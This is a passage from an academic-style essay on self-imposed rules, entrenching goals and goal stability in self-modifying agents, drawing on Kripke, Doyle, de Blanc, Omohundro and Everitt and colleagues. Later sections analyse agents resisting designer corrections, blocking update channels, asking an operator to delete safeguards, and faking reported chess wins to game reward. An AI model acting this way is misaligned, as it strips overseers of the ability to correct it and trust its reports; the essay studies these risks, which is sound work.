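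Self-imposed rules about thinking seem especially easy to break without noticing. Someone may resolve to give flattering evidence no more weight than unflattering evidence, but a bias towards flattering evidence may also affect their judgement of whether they have kept the resolution.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) develops a more radical version of the problem. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

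x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your past answers fit addition, but they also fit quus, a function that matches addition in every case you have worked out and gives 5 for 68 and 57. A sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant addition, so that you should answer 125 to "68 + 57" rather than 5. Any instructions you gave yourself do not settle this, because they were in words that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. Your disposition to answer 125 does not settle it either, because you are also disposed to make mistakes, and a rule is supposed to determine which answers are mistakes.

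The same argument applies to r. Everything the researcher has done so far also fits a rule that matches r for papers published before 2030 but requires her to reject all later ones.

Kripke reads Wittgenstein as conceding that no fact about the individual alone answers the sceptic. We say that someone means addition when their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they do not. On this reading, Robinson Crusoe can follow rules on his island, but only in the sense that we apply our community's tests to him. Even a wholly self-imposed rule that nobody else ever heard of would then depend on other people for its meaning.

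Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied in 1984 that a "practice", in Wittgenstein's sense, requires regular activity but not several participants, so a solitary person could write down a rule, use it and correct his own mistakes. A. J. Ayer had argued in 1954 that all checking ends in somebody's own recognition, since even if a neighbour corrects you, you still have to recognise what the neighbour said. Simon Blackburn and Paul Boghossian, among others, applied the sceptic's argument to the community, which has also given only finitely many answers and makes mistakes. If those facts prevent one person from meaning addition, adding more people doesn't obviously help.

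John McDowell traced the error to an earlier assumption, that one must interpret a rule before following it. That assumption leads to the same kind of regress as the Tortoise's demand for a further premise at every step.

These replies make it doubtful that rule-following requires a community, but other people may still help an agent follow rules more accurately. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) says that people have very limited access to the processes behind their own behaviour and their reports of their intentions can be very inaccurate. It also describes experiments in which people detected faint signals better after discussing their experiences, even when nobody told them the right answers.

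An artificial agent could keep an inspectable record of its rules and states. If r is in the record and the agent's state is {a, r}, anyone who can read the record can see that c is missing, whatever the agent reports. The record provides the independent check that Wittgenstein's diarist lacks, provided that the agent can't quietly alter it. If it can, consulting the record is like buying a second copy of a newspaper to confirm what the first one said.

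The record does not answer Kripke's sceptic, because it contains a symbol for r and something must still determine what that symbol requires. In Doyle's theory, the meaning function ι determines this, and the theorist stipulates ι. Kripke considered the suggestion that a machine could settle the matter and replied that real machines break down. Whether a slipping gear is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, since another designer might have wanted the gear to slip. So even if a machine chose its own rule, the standard for following it may come partly from the machine's designer.

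The agent also cannot learn from a record whether an attitude belongs in its state. Checking r only establishes whether the agent has a, the belief that a refereed paper reports the result. If a journal posts papers first and publishes the referees' comments later, somebody has to decide whether a new paper counts as refereed yet. The agent could comply perfectly with r while using "refereed" in a way that nobody else would accept.

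### Whether self-imposed rules are cultural after all

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought people learn to govern themselves by first being governed by others. In *Thought and Language* (1934), he studied young children who talk aloud to themselves while they play or work. He thought this talk helped the child plan and later became silent inner speech. Jean Piaget had regarded it as a sign that a child did not yet take the listener's point of view, and expected it to fade as the child became more social.

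Vygotsky tested this by making tasks harder, for instance by leaving out a pencil a child needed for a drawing. The proportion of self-directed talk nearly doubled. When one boy's pencil broke while he was drawing a tram, he said "It's broken", switched to watercolours and drew a tram that had been in an accident. In other experiments, Vygotsky placed children among deaf children or children who spoke a different language, and self-directed talk fell sharply. This suggested that the children hadn't yet fully separated speaking to themselves from speaking to others.

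In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) make a related claim about explicit metacognition, the slow, conscious monitoring and control of one's own thinking, which suffers when a person has other things to attend to. They argue that people learn from others how to tell feelings such as doubt and fear apart, what those feelings indicate, and how to communicate them.

Some of what people learn this way closely resembles a rule for their own reasoning. Teachers tell children taking difficult multiple-choice tests to reread the question if an answer seems obvious. People normally treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is true. But when experimenters showed participants false statements that were easy to read and true ones that were hard to read, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsity.

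According to Heyes and colleagues, the most compelling evidence comes from teaching and training. Programmes in American and European schools that taught pupils to set goals and question themselves improved their learning in reading and mathematics. In one experiment, feedback on people's confidence in a perceptual task also made their confidence more accurate in a memory task, which suggests they had learned more than how to do the first task. In another, people randomly assigned to mindfulness training became better at judging their own memory than people given advice on nutrition.

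There is less evidence from cultural comparisons. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and brain imaging suggests that the difference goes beyond manners. But when Heyes and colleagues wrote, they knew of no comparable research on whether cultures differ in how well confidence tracks accuracy. They also acknowledge that there is less evidence for the stronger claim that cultural selection has shaped metacognition over generations than for the claim that people learn it from others.

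Training studies show that other people can change how someone monitors their own thinking, but not that most people acquired the ability this way, since teaching can change a skill that people would have developed in some form without it. The studies also concern deliberate self-monitoring, while laws of thought operate automatically. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) separates the two, proposing one system of metacognition for control within a person and another for sharing information between people. If this is right, culture may shape how people discuss and choose their rules more than how they carry them out.

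An agent could still make particular rules of its own even if its ability to make rules came entirely from its culture, just as people write new sentences in a language they learned from others. A student who lists her errors may notice that she tends to misread questions about percentages, and resolve to read those twice. She learned to read, count and make resolutions from other people, but none of them gave her that rule.

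### Authorship and endorsement

Perhaps who wrote a rule matters less than whether the agent endorses it. A physicist may have learned as a student to check the units in every calculation and now be glad of the habit. Someone else may have decided, during a bad year, to assume that friends who praise him are only being polite. He made that rule himself, but may later see it as a symptom of his unhappiness and be annoyed that he still follows it.

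Doyle refers to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory that a person is a being with attitudes towards its own attitudes. Frankfurt compared two addicts who both crave a drug. One wants the craving to move him, and the other wishes it would not. On this kind of view, a rule is the agent's own if the agent wants it to govern its thinking, wherever the rule came from.

An agent's endorsement of her values can also come from outside her. In Alfred Mele's example from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a university has a philosopher named Beth brainwashed overnight to give her the values of Ann, a more industrious colleague. Beth now fully endorses working all day, but it is hard to believe that these values are as much hers as they are Ann's. John Christman suggested adding a historical condition, that the agent would not have resisted the process that produced the value if she had attended to it. But Beth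 might not object even to the brainwashing if she judges it by her new values, so it matters which values she uses.

The problem is sharper for artificial agents because one designer may supply both a rule and the standards by which the agent judges it. Doyle raises the problem at the end of his 1988 report. An agent that chooses how to change itself must ask whose values it is using to choose. It can answer only with values it has inherited or adopted, and it can then ask why it should have those values and not others.

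Endorsing a rule should make some difference to what an agent does. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, distinguishes commitment to a norm from mere conformity to it. He follows Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a committed agent must be ready to criticise itself or accept criticism when it falls short, and to try to do better. Doyle's agent never breaks a law of thought while it has that law, so it has no breaches to criticise. But Bilgrami's account also applies when an agent loses the disposition to comply. If a fault deleted r, an agent that had been committed to r would want to restore it, while one that had merely conformed would carry on without it.

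Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone will soon be able to read beliefs and desires from the internal states of AI systems, so he proposes a behavioural test. He claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it can adapt its way of thinking when its internal limits change, so that it continues to pursue the goal as well as those limits allow. For example, an agent that lost the memory it used for records of failed replications would need to replace r with another way of judging results. One could object that a designer might build in both the goal and the flexibility. The test would then show that the agent pursues the goal well without showing that the goal is its own.

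*The Varieties of Normativity* instead distinguishes self-imposed from supplied rules by the source of the commitment. A promise binds because of conventions about promising, which are imposed from outside. Forming an intention is optional, but the commitment that follows comes from the nature of intending. If a professor tells students every semester that he still intends to tidy his office and never does, they may conclude, without relying on any convention about offices, that he has no such intention or that he is irrational. This explains why an intention can commit someone without an outside authority, but it does not distinguish Beth's implanted intentions from Ann's.

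Some developers of language models now say they want their models to endorse the rules they are given as well as comply with them. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train its Claude models, and the document describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for their character. It says that Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, though it includes some absolute prohibitions, and that the company tries to explain its reasons. Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a "reflective equilibrium" in which it endorses the document's core values on careful reflection, because imposed values, the document argues, are likely to be brittle. Anthropic asks current models for feedback but makes the revisions itself. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi wants the company to commit to consulting the latest model about every change and to saying publicly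 when it overrides the model's view. A third-party summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, describes a test in which Anthropic showed the document to four models and asked each 25 times whether they endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview said yes at the start of all 25 responses, while Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. These answers are weak evidence of endorsement because Anthropic uses the document to train its models, so a model might agree with it for the same reason that Beth agrees with Ann.

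### Obligations and self-made rules in formal models

Computer scientists have modelled the conflict between supplied rules and an agent's own plans. *The BOID architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent with a component each for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains conditional rules, and the outputs of different components can conflict. The obligations represent what others require of the agent, while the intentions are its own earlier commitments.

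An invented example shows how the ranking of the components matters. A researcher's agent has just read a refereed paper and has four rules:

- Obligation: given a refereed paper, check the result.
- Intention: given a refereed paper, do not check the result.
- Belief: checking the result means missing today's deadline.
- Obligation: if you will miss a deadline, warn the editor.

Suppose the agent applies its rules one at a time, always choosing the highest-ranked one that applies and skipping any that would contradict an earlier conclusion. Beliefs rank first. If obligations rank above intentions, the agent decides to check the result, infers that it will miss the deadline and decides to warn the editor. If intentions rank higher, it decides not to check, and the other two rules never apply. The first case also shows why Broersen and colleagues include feedback loops, which let the agent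 consider the effects of an action before committing to it.

*A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) classifies agents by how they resolve conflicts among their beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. A social agent, for instance, ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish one does the reverse. If beliefs always come first, the other three can be ranked in six ways.

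The ranking determines which rule wins, but not whether the agent endorses it. An obligation can prevail in a social agent that has no view about whether the obligation is a good one. If the designer fixes the ranking, even the agent's loyalty to its own intentions is a supplied rule. *BOID*, a later development (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022), aims to make explicit the reasoning behind adopting and prioritising goals, which would at least give the agent something to examine.

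The intentions in this architecture are also weaker than laws of thought. In the example, the agent can decide to check a refereed result while keeping its intention not to check such results.

In *Formalizing Kant's Rules*, Evans, Sergot and Stephenson give self-imposed rules a more basic role. They read Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* as a theory of how an agent turns raw sensations into experience of a world. The agent constructs private mental objects from its sensations and applies general labels to them, such as "human" or "mortal". A rule is a procedure that leads from some acts of labelling to others. The judgement that all humans are mortal is the rule "whenever you label something human, also label it mortal". The judgement that some humans are uneducated is the permission "whenever you label something human, you may also label it uneducated".

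The first resembles a simple reason with no exceptions. The second has no equivalent among the rules in Doyle's theory, because a permission on its own does not rule out any state.

Evans and colleagues insist that such rules connect acts, which are neither true nor false. Kant wanted to explain how thoughts come to be about the world, so he could not start with rules connecting thoughts that were already about it. On this reading, an agent can have experience only because it makes rules for itself. Doyle's agent, by contrast, already has beliefs about the world when it considers which rules to adopt.

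Evans and colleagues compare thinking with chess, where pushing a piece of wood across a board counts as moving a knight only in the right circumstances. An agent's rules likewise count as judgements only if they fit together into a unified picture of a world. The agent does not choose the requirements for this unity, which are rules about rules and play a similar role to the fixed part of a constitution.

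In *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021), Richard Evans and colleagues describe a program that takes a series of sensor readings and searches for rules that would produce them and also meet conditions of unity based on Kant's. They tested it on tasks including nursery tunes and the number and letter sequences used in intelligence tests, and reported that it matched human performance on the sequences. No programmer wrote the rules it finds, so in that sense the program is their author. But its designers supplied the conditions of unity and the search procedure, and the program has no attitude towards the rules that would let it endorse or reject them.

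## Whether a rule can protect itself and a goal from amendment

An agent that can abandon any of its rules might try adopting an entrenched rule, one that forbids its own removal. Doyle does not ask whether this would work, but we can find out from his definitions of legal states and satisfying changes. Any steps below that are not credited to him apply those definitions.

Suppose an agent reviews scientific studies and has the goal g, to report results accurately. It expects that the goal h, to report results that attract attention, may one day tempt it, so it looks for a rule that will keep g in place.

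### Why a rule about states is not enough

The obvious candidate is m, "hold g", a rule about states that applies unconditionally. Of the four sets that g and m can form, only {m} is illegal. An agent in {g, m} can therefore move straight to the empty set.

The rule can even disappear along with the goal. Suppose the agent intends to drop g. Removing g alone would leave {m}, and restoring g to repair that state would defeat the agent's intention, so the agent has to drop its safeguard, m, as a side effect. In Doyle's terms, this is accommodation.

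"Hold g and this rule" fails in the same way, as would any number of similar rules. Under such rules, whether a state is legal depends only on what it contains, so the agent's current state doesn't limit which states can come next. The agent can protect g only if something in its current state restricts the next one.

### A rule that carries itself forward

Rules about changes can do this. Let e be the rule "the next state contains g and e". Doyle represents what an intention requires of a change by the pairs of present and next states that it allows, so for a change from S to S′,

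(S, S′) ∈ ι(e) exactly when g ∈ S′ and e ∈ S′.

Assume that every change satisfies all the rules in the state the agent is leaving. Then e secures both itself and g, by induction:

- The starting state S_0 contains e.
- If S_t contains e, the change to S_{t+1} must satisfy e, so S_{t+1} contains both g and e.
- Therefore every state after S_0 contains both.

The rule e has to mention itself as well as the goal g. If e required only that the next state contain g, the agent could drop e at the first step and g at the second. A second rule protecting e would delay this by one step, and a stack of n such rules would keep g for n steps. Because e refers to itself, it protects g indefinitely, as an endless stack would.

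Self-reference caused a problem for the rule "this rule is absent", but e only requires the next state to contain g and e itself. Two rules can have the same effect without either mentioning itself, if one requires the next state to contain g and the second rule, and the second requires it to contain the first. Doyle also follows the philosopher John Searle in regarding every intention as self-referential, because someone who intends to do something intends to do it as a result of that intention.

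However, the proof shows only that g stays in the agent's state. Doyle's agent carries out its intentions in order of priority, and e doesn't stop it from ranking everything else above g. An agent could obey e forever without ever reporting anything accurately. A stronger rule would also require the next state to rank g first.

### How the protection breaks down

The proof assumes that every change satisfies the rules in force at the time, which is impossible if the rules conflict. Let d be the belief that accurate reports are harming the agent's employer, and f the rule "if d is present now, g is absent from the next state". In the state {d, e, f, g}, e requires the next state to contain g and f requires it not to. If the agent resolves the conflict by postponing e, the next state may lack both g and e, so missing one step can end the protection. The agent might still keep e, because it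 makes as few changes as possible. Then g returns once the agent has stopped believing d, but nothing guarantees that e will last that long.

The agent could also entrench a priority by requiring the next state to contain g, the rule, and a priority that puts the rule first. This would defeat f, but not a second entrenched rule with an equal claim to come first. The agent could adopt such a rival without violating e, since a state that contains both rules is legal. The conflict would appear only at the next step, when no change could satisfy both.

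Some changes also bypass the agent's reasoning. Doyle notes that external or bodily influences can alter an agent's attitudes, but sets such changes aside to concentrate on reasoning. Suppose that a memory fault deletes e with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step. The chance that e survives 10,000 steps is about 37%. Now suppose that there are two rules, each requiring the next state to contain g and both rules, and that faults are independent. If a fault deletes one rule, the other restores it, so the protection ends only if both are deleted in the same step. The chance of that happening within 10,000 steps is about 1 in 10,000.

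Copies are less useful against a person who wants to remove them, and the agent itself may recruit that person. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, argues that supposedly unchangeable components are unrealistic for advanced systems because such a system could ask, bribe or negotiate with others to change them. The rule e permits this. If the agent emails its operator to request the deletion of e, its next state still contains g and e, so the agent has obeyed the rule at every step of its own reasoning even if the operator then deletes e.

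Finally, e protects g only while e is constitutive. A developer who can decide which of the agent's intentions are constitutive could use an update to make e an ordinary intention. The agent would still have e, with the same wording and meaning, but could neglect it like any other plan. An agent with this power over itself could demote e without removing it, unless e also required that e remain constitutive. Doyle's theory of groups allows a body this power over its own future intentions, but his basic theory of a single agent does not.

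### When the words stay and the meaning changes

The proof also assumes that e requires the same thing in every state. Doyle allows an attitude's meaning to vary with the agent's state and circumstances, although he usually leaves this out of his notation. Suppose e were worded "the next state contains my highest-ranked goal and this rule". It would protect g only while g ranked highest, and the same wording would protect h if h overtook g.

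Even if e names g explicitly, the meaning of g can change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal refers to its old ontology (its model of what the world contains) and may have no definite meaning in the new one, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. The agent would still comply with e, which requires only that g be present.

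De Blanc solves this by translating the goal into the new model. Let U assign a value to each state of the old model O_0, and let φ map each state of the new model O_1 to a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state by the average of U over that distribution. To find φ, the agent looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. It tests a pair by translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, translating the result back, and comparing it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe.

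In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program found a φ that matches the new ends with the old ends, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divides the new middle location almost equally between the old second and third. The first row of the table gives the translated values for de Blanc's goal, and the second applies the same φ to a different goal.

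| Goal in the four-location model | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand at location 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal survives intact, but this is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end and both models predict the same observation there. The second goal is more revealing because location 3 in the old corridor was both the third from the left and one step from the right end, and these are different places in the new corridor. The translation gives full value to the place one step from the right end and about half to the third from the left, although the original goal did not distinguish between them.

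De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and an agent with fixed sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. The search also settled on different maps from different starting points, so he reported the best of ten runs. He rejects the alternative of defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes, because designers care about the world and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

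Some concepts carry over more reliably than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that its concept is definable in another agent's model. Call two sets of observations X_1 and X_2, and the concept Λ. It must meet two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X_1 and X_2 are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X_1 alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X_2 alone.

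In one of their examples, two separate portions of a gas are in equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from either portion, and once you know it, the details of one portion give you no more information about the other. Any other model that makes the same predictions about the two portions and explains what they have in common must therefore contain enough information to determine the temperature. So de Blanc's agent may be able to keep its goal after all, if it identifies temperature by this role and not by the movement of atoms.

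The guarantee requires the two models to make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2, but agents often change models because the old predictions were wrong. The corridor models, for example, predict different numbers of steps from one end to the other. Wentworth and Lorell also note that a concept meeting both conditions does not always exist. The concept "accurate" in the reviewing agent's goal might not meet them.

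The blog post *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) concludes that no goal can be stable in an agent whose understanding grows, and that only constraints on how the agent reinterprets its goals can be stable. Its example is the goal "cure cancer", set in 1950, when people took cancer to be a single disease. Biologists later found hundreds of distinct conditions, so the goal no longer specified exactly what to cure. The example shows that better knowledge does not by itself settle what a goal refers to, but it does not show that every goal is unstable, since some concepts survive changes in an agent's model of the world. It still suggests that an agent trying to entrench g should also entrench a way of interpreting it, and a mistake in that method would be as hard to correct as a mistake in g.

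### Putting the goal in the fixed part

A designer can prevent some of these failures by placing g in the fixed part of the constitution, among the background attitudes that every legal state contains. No legal state can then satisfy a rule such as f, which requires a next state without g, so f has to give way. Reclassifying the agent's intentions doesn't affect g either, because g no longer depends on them. A fault could still damage the mechanism that keeps the agent's states legal.

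The goal is then stable by the designer's choice. The agent may be able to recognize that g was a mistake, but every state it can reach by reasoning still contains g, so only someone who can rebuild the agent can remove it. An agent with the entrenched rule e is in much the same position as long as e works, except that it may have adopted e itself.

Goertzel objects that a system with some unchangeable parts and some highly adaptable ones will often find ways around the unchangeable parts. The reviewing agent, for instance, could leave g in place but rank it last. It could also come to count a misleading report as accurate as long as it contains no outright falsehood. To prevent this, the fixed part would also have to specify priorities and meanings, which would give the designer more chances to make a mistake that the agent cannot correct.

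### Judging by present or future preferences

An agent might instead rely on its preferences to protect g. Doyle distinguishes two ways of choosing among several next states that would all carry out an intention. Under predicted conservatism, the agent uses its present preferences. Under ratified conservatism, it accepts a candidate state only if, by the preferences it would have in that state, it would rank that state at least as high as all the others. He borrows the word "ratified" from a similar idea of the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey.

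Suppose the reviewing agent prefers g to h but decides to settle on exactly one of them. Its next state could be G, in which it keeps g, or H, in which it adopts h. In either state, it would prefer the goal it had chosen.

| Preferences used | State ranked first |
|---|---|
| The agent's present preferences | G |
| The preferences it would have in G | G |
| The preferences it would have in H | H |

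Predicted conservatism selects only G. Ratified conservatism accepts both G and H, because the agent would rank G first in G and H first in H, so something else, such as chance, has to decide between them. It therefore does not protect g, and it can even favour h. If the agent would have some doubts in G and rank H slightly higher, but would have no doubts in H, then G would fail the test and H would pass. Ratification is better suited to avoiding states that the agent would immediately want to leave.

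Predicted conservatism protects the goal g only if the agent has not selected an intention to give up g and its preference for g survives. Predicted conservatism chooses among states that carry out the selected intention, so if that intention is to give up g, every candidate lacks g. If the agent does not mind losing its preference for g, it may lose the preference at one step and the goal at the next, just as it could with a rule that protected g but not itself.

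Even an agent that cares only about g may have reason to replace it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips and is ordered to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The AI works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing, so it rewrites its goal, which is the right choice by the preferences it has when it decides. An agent bound by e would have to refuse and accept fewer paperclips.

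### The cost of entrenching a mistake

Doyle thinks people are right to be timid about changing their basic beliefs and desires, because "once one starts changing one's fundamentals, anything can happen." But he defends self-examination, and observes that people often revise their desires after a disappointment. He describes a child who spends a lifetime trying to satisfy a parent's desires and finally finds the achievements unsatisfying. If the child had entrenched those desires, the discovery would have come too late to help.

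Whether entrenching a goal is worthwhile depends on how likely the goal is to be mistaken. Suppose, for illustration, that pursuing a mistaken goal and dropping a good one are each a loss of 100 units. An agent that is free to amend its goal will correct a mistaken goal half the time, but will wrongly drop a good goal one time in 50. An agent with an entrenched goal will do neither. Entrenchment then has the smaller expected loss if the chance that the goal is mistaken is below 1 in 26.

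| Chance that the goal is mistaken | Expected loss if entrenched | Expected loss if amendable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.48 |

With these figures, entrenchment is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below about 3.8%. That chance must include bad wording and later shifts in meaning as well as a poor choice of goal, so a long-lived agent should be especially cautious.

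Leaving everything open to amendment is also dangerous. Doyle ends his main discussion by remarking that a self-governing agent can easily see paths to states in which removing all its values and beliefs is rational. "And that is the end," he adds. Each step might look reasonable by the preferences the agent had at the time. An agent that reached the empty state would have no preferences left by which to judge that it had made a mistake.

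A designer might want to exclude the empty state without choosing a goal for the agent, for instance by requiring every state to contain either g or h. The constitutive logic cannot express this requirement, for the same reason it cannot express a default. If {g} and {h} both conform, their overlap must conform too, and that overlap is the empty state. The designer has to put a particular item in every state or impose a condition separate from the logic.

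*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes the same dilemma for agents that improve themselves. To improve itself, an agent must modify the structures that keep its goals stable, and an agent that revises its goals in response to experience may drift from what its designers intended. Goertzel suggests giving such agents metagoals, or goals about how their other goals should change. Some of his metagoals are meant to make the other goals eventually stop changing, and others to make them change only gradually.

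The first kind relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which applies to a revision procedure F that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. An agent that keeps applying F approaches a single point that F leaves unchanged. For example, let x be the weight that the reviewing agent gives to accuracy, from 0 to 1, and let each revision replace x with 0.5x + 0.3. An agent that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, while one that starts at 0 moves to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. Both approach 0.6. The goal eventually becomes stable, but the procedure doesn't preserve the original goal, because the agent approaches the same point wherever it starts. That is an advantage if the original goal was mistaken and F is well designed. Goertzel works with probability distributions over a system's states and only sketches his proofs, so it remains to be shown that a real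 system's revisions would behave like this.

Another compromise is an entrenched rule with an amendment clause: "unless u is present now, the next state contains g and this rule", where u records a correction from the developer. The induction then protects g until u appears. But if u is only the belief that the developer has sent a correction, the agent could adopt that belief itself whenever it wanted to drop g. So the record has to come through a channel that the agent cannot write to.

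The agent might also try to stop the developer from using the channel, since an update would end its pursuit of g. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies goals under which an agent accepts updates, and one of its definitions uses the policy that would be best if goals persisted despite updates sent through designated channels. An agent that planned this way would see no benefit in blocking an update, because it would plan as if the update left its goal unchanged.

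## What theory and experiment say about goals in self-modifying agents

An agent may not need an entrenched rule to keep its goals. If it judges each possible change to itself by its present goals, it will usually reject a change that would alter them. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In one of his examples, an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would then destroy books instead of collecting them, which is terrible by its present values, so it has a reason to resist the alteration. The same reasoning applies to most goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later self still pursues it.

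Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its goal if the goal concerns its own definition, if storing the goal takes up too much scarce memory, or if the change would influence others, as when an agent that visibly came to value revenge might deter attackers. In each case the agent still uses its present goal to judge the change, as the paperclip maximiser does when it rewrites its goal to get more paperclips.

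### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and worked out which agents it covers. In their model, the agent takes an action at each step and then receives a percept (an observation). A utility function u gives each history of actions and percepts a number from 0 to 1. The agent adds up these numbers over time, discounting later ones by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) per step. A policy selects an action for every possible history.

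Each action has two parts: what the agent does in the world, and which policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. Write h for the history up to and including step t, E for the expected value, and V for the value of what comes afterwards. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they value an action:

- A hedonistic agent uses E[u_{t+1}(h) + γV(h)]. It judges each step by the utility function it will have chosen by then.
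- An ignorant agent uses E[u_t(h) + γV^π(h)]. It judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy π will choose all its later actions, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent uses E[u_t(h) + γV^{π_{t+1}}(h)]. It also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy that it actually installs.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step while it tries to win, but only 0.1 after it stops trying.

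| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of exploiting the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as before, so it is indifferent. The realistic agent expects one more step of proper play, worth 0.5, and then steps worth 0.1 each, for a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.4.

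Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications and may damage itself by accident. For a realistic agent whose first policy π_1 is optimal, every later policy π_t satisfies

Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h))

at every history h that the agent actually reaches. Here Q_1 is the realistic value of an action by the original utility function, so the later policies serve the original goal as well as the first one would have.

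The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent still acts optimally at step t and considers a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept some chance of occurring, so this successor has a lower expected value than the original policy, and the agent doesn't install it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way.

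Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion by allowing an agent to modify itself only when the change strictly increased value. Everitt and colleagues point out that under this condition the result holds even for ignorant agents, since an agent that is indifferent to a change gains nothing by making it. Their own theorem covers realistic agents regardless of how they break ties.

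A realistic agent judges changes by its present preferences, as an agent with the conservatism Doyle predicted would. But it uses its utility function to choose everything it does, so it has no separate stage at which it could first select an intention to give up its goal.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent's first policy is perfectly optimal, given its beliefs and its utility function.
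- It knows what each modification would do.
- Its beliefs and utilities do not depend on which modifications it has made, except through their effects on its behaviour.
- Nobody else changes its utility function.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent interfering with its evidence. A realistic chess-playing agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened, because its utility depends on the reported reward.

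Keeping the original goal can also be a drawback. If the designers specified u_1 wrongly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, the agent will want to stop the learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since trying actions that seem worse lowers expected utility in the short run.

### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

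In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object to Omohundro's conclusion, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, including preserving their goals.

Suppose the agent that reviews studies has the goal g, to report results accurately. On Monday it drops g, and on Tuesday it writes a misleading report. It never failed at a goal while it had that goal, because it had not yet misreported anything on Monday and no longer had g on Tuesday. The argument extends the earlier point about the poisoner, who can satisfy the demand to take the means to his end by giving up the end. Southan and colleagues claim only that an AI system that dropped its goals would not be making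 an instrumental mistake, not that AI systems will do so.

Critics reply that the agent can already compare its options on Monday. It expects no misleading reports on Tuesday if it keeps g and one if it drops g, so dropping g is worse by the goal it has while deciding. Defenders answer that the misleading report counts as a failure only by a goal the agent will no longer have.

The two sides seem to be describing different goals: "my reports are accurate" and "my reports are accurate as long as I have this goal". An agent with the second goal loses nothing by dropping it. Everitt and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that utility does not depend on the record of modifications. Their theorem therefore applies to an agent that cares about the reports themselves, and it predicts what that agent will do, whether or not a philosopher would call doing otherwise irrational.

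Omohundro's argument also requires the agent to care about the future. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a new policy takes effect one step after the agent chooses it. A realistic agent with γ = 0 cares only about the present step, so it is indifferent to losing its goal. To be sure of keeping its goal, it would need something like the entrenched rule e, "the next state contains g and e".

### Why an agent would have a fixed goal

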